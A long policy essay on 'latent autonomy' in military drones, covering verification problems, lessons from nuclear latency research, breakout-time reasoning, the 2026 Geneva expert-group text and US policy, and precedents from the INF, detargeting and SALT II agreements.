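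Inspecting drones for hidden autonomy would also put military secrets at far greater risk than inspecting civilian nuclear plants does, though commercial secrets would matter less. Inspectors under the NPT visit civilian plants, and Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accepted these visits because nuclear technology is so isolated from everything else an army does. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage, but they raised no wider security objection and saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb. Drone inspectors would have to look inside weapons that an army expects to use in its next war, and perhaps inside the targeting network that connects them.

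Without a civilian category, honest states also lose a way to show good faith. A country whose nuclear programme is supposed to be civilian has no good reason to prepare a nuclear test site, so finding one is strong evidence of cheating. An army has a lawful reason for nearly everything an autonomous mode requires, including live firing, target recognition and secrecy. However, inspectors would have much less of the civilian economy to search. They could concentrate on armed forces and their suppliers and leave out the huge number of commercial and hobby drones, although a state might still hide its software in a civilian company.

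Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI in general to fall into the dead zone. Any sign of what a system is for would probably be hidden in its source code, and states would refuse to show code that might expose other systems. They suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, but admit that this allows a response only after the damage is done. For autonomous weapons, that would mean banning attacks without human supervision and tolerating dormant autonomous modes.

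The history of rockets also suggests making the permitted version look different. Silos were built to protect missiles from attack and helped verification only as a side effect. A treaty would have to create such a difference on purpose, for instance through the fixed hardware limits that Lamberth and Scharre propose. Armies would then have to accept weapons they could not easily upgrade.

Better monitoring tools may not remove the conflict between detecting cheating and protecting secrets. Daley describes a loop in the monitoring of AI training, in which software that helps inspectors spot cheating also helps them extract secrets from the same data. The inspected state therefore restricts what it hands over. This raises doubts about its compliance, which opponents of the agreement use to demand more access. Daley wants inspected states to be able to check exactly what monitors collected,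 kept and disclosed, but concedes that nobody has shown that this would work against another government's intelligence services.

### Does the ability to build a bomb deter anyone?

If outsiders cannot confirm that a force lacks an autonomous mode, states may have to tolerate rivals that have one. Research on nuclear latency offers some evidence about the possible consequences, since it covers whether a country is safer when others know it could build a bomb.

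*The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes three ways the ability to build nuclear weapons might deter a rival. In what Fuhrmann calls deterrence by proliferation, a country threatens to build them if a rival does something it opposes. President Nasser of Egypt did this in 1961, when he vowed to match an Israeli bomb. In deterrence by delayed attack, the country threatens to build a bomb after a war starts and then use it. Deterrence by doubt relies on the fear that the country already has a bomb. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that his troops might face a nuclear device, although Iraq had none.

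Statistical studies disagree about whether nuclear latency deters adversaries. Fuhrmann and Tkach's data on enrichment and reprocessing plants gave preliminary evidence that it does. Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, compared latency with various military and bargaining outcomes and concluded that it "invites coercion without producing deterrence".

Countries choose whether to build these plants, and a country that feels threatened has more reason to build one. Frequent threats against latent states may therefore be a cause of their latency as well as a result. Fuhrmann later wrote that it was unclear whether his study or the other one had shown cause and effect. He also objected that neither had identified the conditions under which latency deters.

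Fuhrmann's 2024 book, *Influence Without Arms*, combines statistical analysis with 20 case studies. For the statistical part, *Reaping Rewards* (Fuhrmann, 2024) uses methods designed to isolate cause and effect to examine what follows when a country first becomes latent. The outcomes studied include deadly military disputes, international crises and American troop deployments.

The results depend on whether the country has decided to build a bomb. Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, reports that countries with sensitive plants but a "restrained" programme had fewer crises, and that their rivals were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Countries with a determined weapons programme had less reliable deterrence and a greater risk of arms races and preventive attack. Earlier studies mixed the two groups, which could help explain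 why they disagreed. His theory predicts that the benefits may be small and inconsistent even for restrained countries.

Iran's experience shows that latent deterrence depends heavily on what rivals believe. In December 2024 Ford thought that Iran's closeness to a bomb had helped to deter President Biden, who opposed an Israeli strike on its nuclear sites. In April 2025 Fuhrmann judged Iran's technology well suited to latent deterrence, but warned that some American and Israeli officials believed Iran was determined to build a weapon. Israel and the United States attacked two months later. Iran's short breakout time did not protect it from rivals who distrusted it, and may have made them more eager to strike. In a book that Fuhrmann cites, Volpe argues that a country very close to a bomb struggles to convince others that it will stop there.

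Fuhrmann has kept his theory since the attack. His *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026) lists three conditions that favour successful latent deterrence: the ability to make fissile material, the ability to reassure others, and stakes high enough to make the threat believable. *When personalism matters* (2024) reports that researchers also disagree about whether latent states start more conflicts.

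### Virtual arsenals and the race to rearm

In 1984 the disarmament advocate Jonathan Schell proposed that nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them. He expected that the victim's ability to rearm and retaliate would deter attackers, and that the danger of accidental nuclear war would fall. Others later called such a system virtual nuclear arsenals. Michael Mazarr, one of its leading proponents, wrote in 1997 that it offered "enormous potential", but accepted that it was too undeveloped for anyone to make a final case for it. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* traces this debate.

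A version of the idea dates to 1946, when the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American plan for international control of atomic energy, accepted that no guard force could stop a country from seizing the nuclear plants on its own soil. As Ford points out, the report proposed placing similar plants in other countries, so that they could do the same if one country broke the rules.

Mutual latent autonomy would work much the same way. Each army would keep its weapons under human supervision because, if it made them fully autonomous, the others could soon do the same.

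Critics of virtual arsenals thought a crisis would set off a race to rearm. The strategist Herman Kahn called this a "mobilization war", in which the side that rearmed faster could dominate the other. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, expected countries to hurry "lest a newly rearmed state somehow gain an advantage". Thomas Schelling added that a country afraid of losing the race might start a preventive war. Sir Michael Quinlan, a former British defence official, doubted that every leader would be far-sighted enough to fear a weapon that did not yet exist.

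No historical case can settle the argument, because the world has never had only virtual arsenals. But the fear of preventive war has some basis. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which countries seriously considered attacking an adversary's nuclear plants.

### Would mutual latent autonomy be stable?

Fuhrmann identifies three obstacles to latent nuclear deterrence: the punishment comes late, building a bomb burdens the defender too, and the attempt may provoke an attack. A dormant autonomous mode would nearly remove the delay and the burden. A state that could switch its drones to autonomous operation within an hour, and switch them back later, could credibly threaten to respond in kind. But this threat is much milder than a nuclear one, because matching a rival's move removes the rival's advantage without punishing it further.

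Latent autonomy gives rivals little reason to start a preventive war in peacetime, because an air strike can set back an enrichment programme but cannot destroy software that a state has copied to a dozen other places. The danger comes in a crisis, when each side might want to switch its weapons to autonomous operation before the other does.

The gain from switching first depends on how long the attacker can fight with autonomous weapons before its rival has them too:

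head start = rival's breakout time − warning time

Warning time is the time between the rival noticing the conversion and beginning its own, and the attack. If it is longer than the rival's breakout time, the attacker has no head start. The table uses two breakout times from the invented drone force, an hour for a dormant mode and 10 days for finished software that technicians still have to install.

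| Attacker's breakout time | Rival's breakout time | Warning time | Attacker's head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | None | 1 hour |
| 10 days | 10 days | 9 days | 1 day |
| 10 days | 10 days | None | 10 days |
| 1 hour | 10 days | None | 10 days |

When both armies have dormant autonomous modes, neither can gain more than an hour's lead by cheating, even without monitoring. This is the best argument for tolerating latent autonomy. A state that can follow a cheating rival almost at once gives up little by keeping its weapons supervised, and it has less need to cheat as a precaution.

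The same dormant modes fail the breakout inequality. The two tests give different results because the inequality checks whether other states have time to stop the conversion or prepare for it, while the head start measures how soon a rival can copy it.

If a treaty removed dormant modes but one party secretly kept its own, as in the last row, the honest party could be ten days behind instead of an hour. Removing the modes makes both sides safer only if monitors can find hidden ones, or if the honest party's other defences would last ten days.

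An hour's head start is harmless only if the rival can still make its own force autonomous afterwards. An opening attack might destroy the rival's drones in their depots or the network that carries the order to switch, and jamming could block the order. A state that feared this might set its drones to switch automatically if they lost contact. It could then respond even after losing its headquarters, but a technical fault or an enemy jammer might make its whole force autonomous by accident.

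Leaders in a crisis also have to act without knowing what the other side intends. Let q be a state's estimate of the chance that its rival will attack with autonomous weapons. Let L be the extra loss it would suffer during the rival's head start if it waited, and k the cost of switching when no attack was coming, such as accidents, a broken treaty or a frightened rival. If switching would prevent the whole of that loss, it makes sense as a precaution when

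q × L > k

A dormant mode lowers L, because the state can catch up sooner, and lowers k, because switching is easy to do and to undo. Whether it makes the state readier to switch depends on which falls by the larger proportion. To take invented figures, suppose that a state without a dormant mode has an L of 100 and a k of 10, so it starts converting its force when it puts the chance of attack above 10%. A dormant mode then cuts k to 1. If the state would lose only 5 in the first hour, it can wait until the chance of attack exceeds 20%. If it would lose 60 in that hour, it switches at anything above about 2%, a threshold that almost any serious crisis would pass.

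Latent autonomy is therefore most likely to be stable between large, dispersed forces that expect a long war, where an hour makes little difference. It is least stable where a few targets could decide the outcome, such as warships within range of each other or a small country's air-defence radars. Faster reaction, which Altmann identifies as the main motive for autonomous attack, would matter most there. Fear could also escalate, because if one side switches to autonomy as a precaution, the other has more reason to expect an attack. Both could later agree to switch back, but neither could easily confirm that the other had done so.

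Latent nuclear deterrence also relies on rivals being able to see the capability. Fuhrmann argues that an enrichment plant works as a signal because it is expensive, so a country that builds one probably means to keep the option of a bomb. The country can then show restraint by letting inspectors in. A state could announce that its drones had a dormant autonomous mode, but rivals would not know whether it worked in combat, and the state could not easily prove that the mode was off. Rivals would probably have to assume that the mode existed and might be on. That comes close to deterrence by doubt, which Fuhrmann considers the most likely of his three kinds to provoke an attack.

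Restraint between two countries can also fail because of a third. Fuhrmann notes that South Korea's restraint was largely irrelevant to North Korea's decision to build nuclear weapons, because North Korea was more worried about the United States. Similarly, a state might make its drones autonomous to counter one enemy and, in doing so, alarm a neighbour that had kept its own drones under human supervision.

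Monitoring could lengthen the warning time and shrink the head start, but states have to want it. Daley argues that rivals in an AI race will value mutual warning only if neither expects a short lead to bring lasting dominance. The same should be true of armies with latent autonomy. If two rival armies both believed the first hour would decide the war, the one that expected to switch to autonomy first would have no reason to accept monitoring that alerted the other.

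## Do current rules cover a weapon that could act alone but does not?

A rule on autonomous weapons can take three forms. A capability ban forbids weapons that can attack autonomously, even if nobody uses them that way. A use ban forbids autonomous attacks but lets states own weapons that could carry them out. A control duty requires human control over every attack. These are not legal terms, and real texts often mix them.

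### One drone under three rules

Suppose an army has a drone with two modes. In normal mode, it finds a target and waits for an operator to order the attack. In autonomous mode, it attacks any vehicle that matches its target library, with nobody watching. The army has never switched on the autonomous mode.

A capability ban makes the drone illegal as soon as technicians install that mode. The army could comply by deleting the mode from every drone, but the effect depends on what "capable" means. If the ban covers only what a drone can do with its present software, the army can keep a copy of the mode on a server. In the invented force of 2,000 drones, having to reinstall it would raise the breakout time from an hour to 10 days. If the ban also covers whatever a drone could do after an update, it outlaws almost every armed drone with a camera and a suitable computer. That is close to the ban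 on all armed uncrewed vehicles that Altmann would prefer but does not expect.

Under a ban on use, the army can build the drone, deploy it and keep the dormant mode installed. The breakout time stays at an hour, and other states get legal grounds to punish an autonomous attack but no warning of it.

A control duty and a use ban can give opposite results. A use ban permits an operator to approve every target without reviewing it, because a human still orders each attack, but a strict control duty would forbid this. If a commander instead draws a box around an enemy tank column, sets a limit of twenty minutes and launches a drone in autonomous mode, the use ban forbids the attack, but a government could argue that the limits on place, time and target amount to human control.

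The table's entries follow from these definitions, not from any treaty.

| | Capability ban | Use ban | Control duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the autonomous mode installed but off | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Keeping the software on a server | Allowed, unless the ban covers future updates | Allowed | Allowed |
| Approving targets unread | Allowed, if the drone has no autonomous mode | Allowed | Forbidden, if the duty is strict |
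| Attacking autonomously within a commander's limits | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed, if the limits count as control |

### Geneva's definition

The most detailed international text is the final report of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group, which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted the report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report lists elements that a future agreement could include, but it is not itself a treaty.

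GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, described a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. By September 2026, the key words in the definition were "is capable of". Shortly before the adoption, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, stated the group's shared understanding for the record. According to an automatic transcript published by the UN, he said, "What matters is what a system is capable of doing." He added that the designers' purpose and the system's primary function are irrelevant, and that the group had considered definitions based on them but not adopted any.

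On that reading, the two-mode drone is a LAWS even while an operator orders every attack. Phalanx and Patriot apparently are too, so the category is wider than fully autonomous weapons. A drone whose autonomous software is still on a server is a less clear case. The drone cannot run that software until someone installs it, so it is probably not yet "capable", but the chair did not address the case. The phrase "functionally integrated combination" suggests that a targeting network and the drones it commands could together count as one weapon.

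In den Bosch also explained that, in the definition, a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they name only a category and the system picks objects within it, the system still falls under the definition. Two earlier cases can be classified by inference from this. A swarm hunting the scattered tanks of a formation that a brigade had chosen would probably fall outside the definition, while a Molniya sent to a petrol station to attack anything resembling a propane tank would fall inside it.

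The chair called all this a "working characterization", so governments have agreed to work from this description but could still change it. The December draft explicitly left room to exclude some types of weapon.

### What the Geneva text would permit

Although the definition depends on capability, most of the rules attached to it concern use. The December draft forbids using a LAWS that is inherently indiscriminate, that cannot otherwise comply with the laws of war, or whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as those laws require. This is much narrower than a ban on autonomous attacks. If the two-mode drone could reliably recognise tanks in open desert, an army might lawfully use its autonomous mode there.

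One paragraph of the draft did restrict possession. Under it, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that they could not use lawfully, except in small numbers for training and developing countermeasures. On 3 September, in den Bosch removed this paragraph. In the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's meeting, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Even the deleted paragraph would not have covered most dormant modes, because it applied only to weapons with no lawful use.

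The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed something closer to a capability ban for weapons aimed at people. It would prohibit developing or using LAWS that are triggered by the presence of a person or whose target profile represents people. The paper also proposed limiting the targets of LAWS to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Other objects can change status quickly. For example, a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be back in ordinary use by the time a drone strikes it. The proposed prohibition would make a dormant mode illegal if it were trained to recognise people, but not if it were trained to recognise only tanks.

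The draft's control duty is loose enough to permit many autonomous attacks. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and its suggested measures include limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon may make autonomously. The commander who drew a box around the tanks could cite these measures. Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that references to control should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also read the text as allowing autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. A government might stretch that reading to cover a drone programmed to attack by itself when it loses its radio link, since a person would have authorised the rule before launch.

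Software changes are the largest gap in current rules on latent autonomy. The December draft said states should review any modification to an existing LAWS that significantly affects how it identifies, selects and engages targets. The group could not agree on this. At a preparatory meeting a week after the adoption, the United States said there had not been enough time to reach consensus on when and how to review modifications (UN, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript). France said that this subject and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters still needed work.

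The December draft also gave no state a right to check another's weapons. Each government was to conduct its own legal reviews, tests and investigations, and any exchange of information about reviews was voluntary. France told the preparatory meeting, through an interpreter, that the adopted report contained "verification measures", but did not describe them. France may have meant national checks of this kind. Türkiye had already insisted that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data, which an inspector looking for a dormant mode would most want to see.

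### Two more years of drafting

On 21 November 2026 the convention's members responded to the report by giving the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they put off deciding whether it would be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The convention works by consensus, so a few military powers, including the United States and Russia, were able to block a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

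The United States prefers voluntary norms and argues that the laws of war already provide a framework. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) cites a senior diplomat who said the US position had hardened during the six months before September, and two others who said Washington had formally approached at least six countries for support. But the American delegation also praised the new definition and proposed that states voluntarily share how they carry out their legal obligations, as a "confidence building and transparency measure". Rivals could learn from such exchanges how an army says it controls its drones, but not whether a drone has a dormant autonomous mode.

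Russia also considers existing law sufficient. It told the preparatory meeting that human control is important but that each state should choose its own methods. It also said that autonomous weapons could reduce some of the harm of war. According to Le Poidevin, India and Türkiye, like the United States, prefer something closer to guidelines. China has been less specific, welcoming the report and calling for a mandate that everyone could accept.

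Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. Austria had warned in September that another round of discussion would settle nothing. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 130 states that favour a binding instrument in general, but only 76 that had endorsed the group's text as a basis for negotiations. Those endorsements were of versions that predated the final week's deletions. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless judged the adopted text a sufficient foundation.

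Supporters of a treaty do not necessarily want a capability ban. Switzerland, for example, favours prohibiting some systems and regulating others. A binding version of the present elements would give other states a firmer legal basis for objecting to unlawful attacks, but it would probably still let states keep the two-mode drone with its autonomous mode intact.

### When the Pentagon reviews a weapon

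American policy is more precise about modes and modifications. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt only if they have no mode designed to operate autonomously. The two-mode drone would therefore need approval even if the army promised to leave the second mode off. Supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attacks are also exempt if they target objects and not people.

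The directive also requires that if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle loses its radio link, it must not start choosing targets that an operator has not already selected. Unless a drone goes through review as an autonomous weapon, this rules out the hidden trigger described earlier, in which jamming causes the drone to attack without an order.

An approved autonomous weapon already in service needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures make it fundamentally different from the approved version. For lesser changes, engineers must instead rerun earlier software tests to make sure the safety features still work, then test any new operating state the change has introduced. Adding an autonomous mode to a semi-autonomous drone would presumably require senior approval, because the drone would no longer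 qualify for the exemption.

These reviews would add little to American breakout time. The Pentagon reviews a dormant mode when it develops and fields the weapon, so the approvals may be years old by the time a commander wants to switch the mode on. If the software is still in storage, the approval for fielding could cause a delay, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. A sudden war is the most likely reason for both a mass conversion and a waiver. The legal review would still have to take place.

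Other countries also cannot count on the directive staying the same. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update it by 3 September and review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version, or what it would change. CSIS wanted the update to extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to any software that can select and engage targets, including software that commands drones from elsewhere. An army could then no longer avoid a review of its targeting network by pointing out that each drone only carries out commands.

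### Writing the rules into law

Congress may put some of this policy into law, and the Pentagon could not then change those parts by itself. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would make the directive's review process law. The draft would also require weapons to let operators supervise them, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe. It would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a repository of failures and near misses.

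These provisions come closest to a control duty. The two-mode drone could keep its autonomous mode if operators could watch and stop it. Whether it could fly where jamming cuts the link would depend on how the Pentagon interpreted "supervision" and whether a self-destruct timer counted as a way to end an attack. The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it did not mean to discourage such weapons. It also gave a central testing role to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

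The provisions were not law on 3 December, when Congress was still working on the defence bill (The Washington Sun, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, 2026). It is unclear whether the committee's wording on autonomous weapons has survived the negotiations.

### When a supplier sets the limit

A company that supplies military software can also try to restrict how an army uses it. Anthropic sought assurances that its Claude models would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

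Anthropic was in effect asking for a private use ban. How far such a ban could slow a conversion depends on the supplier's hold over its software. If a targeting network needed a model that ran on the supplier's servers, the supplier could refuse to serve it, and the army would have to find and test a replacement. That might add weeks or months to its breakout time. If the army had its own working copy, the supplier would have only a contract to rely on, and a court case would take much longer than an hour. (These are inferences about suppliers in general, not facts about Claude's military use.)

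The court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). An army could be in trouble if a supplier changed or withdrew a model during a war. But the same influence would let the supplier enforce its limit. If governments respond by choosing only software that no outsider can alter or switch off, they will also remove one of the few obstacles to a rapid conversion to autonomy.

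The legal position is unsettled. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

A government that objects to a domestic company's influence over its military software would probably object even more to a rival's inspectors. But it would have more to gain from letting them in, because a treaty would also restrict the rival's drones, while Anthropic's terms would have restricted only American use of Anthropic's models.

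## How did earlier agreements treat weapons that could be converted quickly?

No treaty has dealt with latent autonomy, but governments have argued for a century about machines that new software or a few weeks of shipyard work could turn into prohibited weapons. Some of their agreements counted convertible weapons as already converted. Others tried to make conversion slow or visible, and one relied on a promise that nobody could verify. The two disputes most similar to latent autonomy both involved software.

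### "Software tweaks" in Romania

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. It did not cover missiles launched from ships. The United States therefore destroyed its ground-launched version of the Tomahawk cruise missile and kept the naval one.

In May 2016 an American missile defence site called Aegis Ashore became operational in Romania, and the United States planned a second in Poland. Each site was to hold 24 SM-3 interceptors, according to the Atlantic Council's *Top Pentagon Official Disputes Russian Claims that Aegis Ashore Violates INF Treaty*. The interceptors use the Mk-41 launcher, which American warships also use for Tomahawk missiles, so Russia argued that the sites could fire Tomahawks from land. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range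 Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* quotes a Russian foreign ministry official who called the plan "a massive breach of the INF Treaty" in 2015. In August 2019 Vladimir Putin said that firing such missiles from Romania "only requires software tweaks", according to PBS NewsHour's *Putin says U.S. missile test warrants a response*.

The United States replied with a legal argument and a technical one. The legal argument relied on Article VII of the treaty, published by the Reagan Library (1987). If one launcher had been tested for launching a ground-launched missile, all launchers of that type counted as tested. If one had contained or launched a particular ground-launched missile, all launchers of its type counted as launchers for that missile. Aegis Ashore had never contained, launched or been tested with a banned missile, so the United States said it was legal, and on this reading an unused ability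 to launch one did not count.

The US technical argument was that the sites could not fire Tomahawks. A State Department fact sheet, reproduced at length in DefenseMirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017), said they lacked software, fire control hardware, support equipment and other infrastructure. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesman said that conversion would take "industrial-level construction", according to Truthdig's *Putin Orders Russia to Respond After U.S. Missile Test*. In effect, the two governments disagreed about breakout time, although neither gave a figure in days. A software change might take hours and leave no trace outside, while construction would probably take months and might be visible by satellite.

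On 18 August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from an Mk-41 launcher on land, and the missile flew more than 500 km. Putin said this made the Russian case "indisputable" (Isachenkov, 2019, *Putin orders Russia to respond to U.S. missile test*). The test showed that an Mk-41 on land could fire a Tomahawk, but not that the Romanian site had the equipment to do so. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Tests Ground-Launched Cruise Missile* describes the launcher as the one in Romania "in a different configuration", and the dispute had always been about how hard it was to change the configuration. The 16-day gap doesn't show how hard that would be, because American officials had announced the test in March and, according to Federation of American Scientists' *Sunday's US Missile Launch, Explained*, the Pentagon appeared simply to have bolted a launcher to a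 trailer.

Without access to the sites, Russia had to rely on an American promise. In October 2020 Putin proposed mutual inspections that would have included Aegis Ashore. In January 2022 the United States offered to discuss ways of confirming that neither site held Tomahawks, if Russia gave similar access to two missile bases chosen by the United States (Arms Control Association, *Russia, U.S., NATO Security Proposals*, 2022). Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. The Federation of American Scientists had already suggested that no amount of transparency might satisfy Putin, who seemed to object mainly to any American missile defences in Europe.

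The inspection on offer would also have shown only whether the site's 24 tubes held Tomahawks, which are several metres long, and Russia wanted to know whether the site could fire them if they were brought in. To confirm that it could not, inspectors would have had to examine its software and fire control equipment, which are among the most secret parts of a missile defence system. Only this second kind of inspection would be useful for a drone, because inspectors cannot rule out a dormant autonomous mode by looking for a missile.

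### Missiles aimed at the ocean

During the Senate's hearings on the INF Treaty in 1988, a senator asked whether the Soviet Union could still hit Europe with its longer-range missiles. Frank Carlucci, the defense secretary, agreed that it could, "with some disruption to their programming". He added that nothing in the treaty prevented retargeting.

Six years later, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin made a promise about that kind of programming. In the Moscow Declaration of 14 January 1994, they announced that by 30 May their strategic nuclear missiles would "not be targeted". The text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting* (1998), includes no way to check this. According to a summary by the federation, three of the four American missile types then held no target data. The fourth, the older Minuteman III, had a computer that needed a constant reference for alignment,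 so the Air Force aimed those missiles at open ocean.

Estimates of how quickly either side could reverse detargeting range from seconds to about an hour. The Federation of American Scientists put it at "seconds to minutes". General Igor Sergeyev, who commanded Russia's land-based missiles, told American television in January 1995 that he could retarget and launch most of them from his war room "in a matter of minutes". A Russian admiral said in 1996 that submarine missiles would take an hour, without returning to port. Both remarks appear in Waller's (1997) congressional testimony, *Russian Nuclear Missile De-Targeting and the Presidential Narrative*. The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting a Very Small Comfort* expected the Minuteman III to take longer, but gave no figure. Reversal was so easy because the missiles kept their wartime targets in computer memory, according to the summary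 of physicist Harold Feiveson's *How to lengthen the nuclear fuse* (2000). A stored target list is much like a dormant mode in that both are already in the weapon.

Waller, a critic of the Clinton administration, counted 147 occasions on which its leading members said that no Russian missiles were targeted on the United States, though none of them could have known this. Supporters of the detargeting pledge mostly defended it as a symbol of better relations and as protection if a missile was launched by accident. But Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) Detargeting' Pledge* reports that Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command systems, believed a Russian missile launched by accident would automatically revert to its old target.

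According to the same article, Yeltsin announced in Paris in May 1997 that Russia would remove the warheads from missiles aimed at NATO countries. His aides quickly explained that he had meant only that Russia would stop targeting those countries. Removing the warheads might have been a stronger measure, because a crew can restore a target from a console but has to fetch a warhead from storage and mount it.

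Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, list other proposals to slow a launch physically, such as piling several metres of soil on the silos or removing the missiles' guidance units. American governments have rejected such steps. A 2010 Pentagon review concluded that in a crisis an adversary might attack before the other side had made its missiles ready again. Critics of virtual nuclear arsenals feared the same race to rearm. Brown and Lewis propose instead that the president order the armed forces to plan on retaliating over days, so that nobody feels obliged to launch within minutes. Such an order might well make an American president calmer, but Russia would have no better way to confirm it than it had to confirm the targeting.

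### Counting every missile of a type

The SALT II treaty, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979, allowed each side 1,200 launchers for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Satellites could count silos but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone, so the treaty counted missiles by type. Once a country had flight-tested a missile with multiple warheads of this kind, every missile of that type counted as carrying them, even if it had only one warhead. A similar rule applied to launchers. The Soviet Union also agreed to count all its silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk in Ukraine as multiple-warhead launchers, although some held missiles of another kind.

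Later treaties used the same method. START I, signed in 1991, counted each new type of missile as carrying the largest number of warheads used in any of its flight tests, according to the text published by Equipo Nizkor, a human rights group. The INF Treaty's rules on launchers follow the same reasoning, and the United States took care not to trigger them at Aegis Ashore.

A single test can therefore bring a very large number of weapons under a treaty's limits. In 2021 the US Army fired its new Precision Strike Missile beyond 499 km from HIMARS, a truck-mounted launcher that mostly fires shorter-range rockets. In 2025 Russia pointed out that this would have brought every HIMARS launcher under the INF Treaty's ban, had the treaty still been in force (Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*). Armies will accept such a rule only if they can easily avoid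 carrying out the forbidden test with a permitted weapon.

Somebody also has to notice the test and understand it. The INF Treaty allowed a country to test a naval cruise missile on land if it used a fixed launcher meant only for testing. Russia began testing a new cruise missile in 2008, and American intelligence at first had no reason to think it was anything but a naval or air-launched one. In a later account cited by the Congressional Research Service, Daniel Coats, then director of national intelligence, said Russia had fired a missile to long range from a fixed launcher and to shorter range from a mobile one. The United States eventually concluded that both sets of tests used the same missile. In July 2014, six years after the tests began, it publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty. Russia denied any violation, and had reportedly deployed the missile by early 2017.

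That missile was several metres long and flew hundreds of kilometres from a test range that the United States already watched. A drone trial under a treaty that permits supervised weapons would offer the same cover, and there would be far less to observe.

SALT II barred each side from encrypting radio data from its missile tests when doing so would impede verification. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of violating this ban. The Senate never approved the treaty, but both governments said they would respect its limits. The United States openly exceeded them in November 1986. The counting method outlived the treaty, which suggests that both sides found it workable.

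### Differences a satellite can see

SALT II also had to deal with aircraft. The same airframe might serve as a bomber, a tanker or a patrol plane, and a bomber might or might not carry long-range cruise missiles. The negotiators relied on "functionally related observable differences", visible features that show whether an aircraft can perform a role the treaty limits. Missing bomb-bay doors might qualify, but new paint would not, because a repainted bomber can still drop bombs. The Soviet Union agreed to give such differences to 31 tankers built on a bomber's airframe within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

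The United States used a weaker version on its own B-52s. It added curved fairings where the wings of the cruise-missile carriers met the fuselage, so that Soviet satellites could identify those aircraft. A bomber could carry the missiles with or without the fairings. They served only as a label, so their reliability depended on the United States applying them honestly.

Under SALT II, an unarmed drone did not count as a cruise missile if its external design distinguished it from long-range cruise missiles. The INF Treaty had no such provision, and Russia later complained that armed American drones such as the Reaper met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile because they were unmanned, self-propelled and kept up by aerodynamic lift. The United States answered that "missile" meant a one-way weapon and that its drones returned from their missions. By that reasoning, the treaty would probably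 have banned a ground-launched attack drone that flies 1,000 km and explodes, although its negotiators did not have such weapons in mind in 1987.

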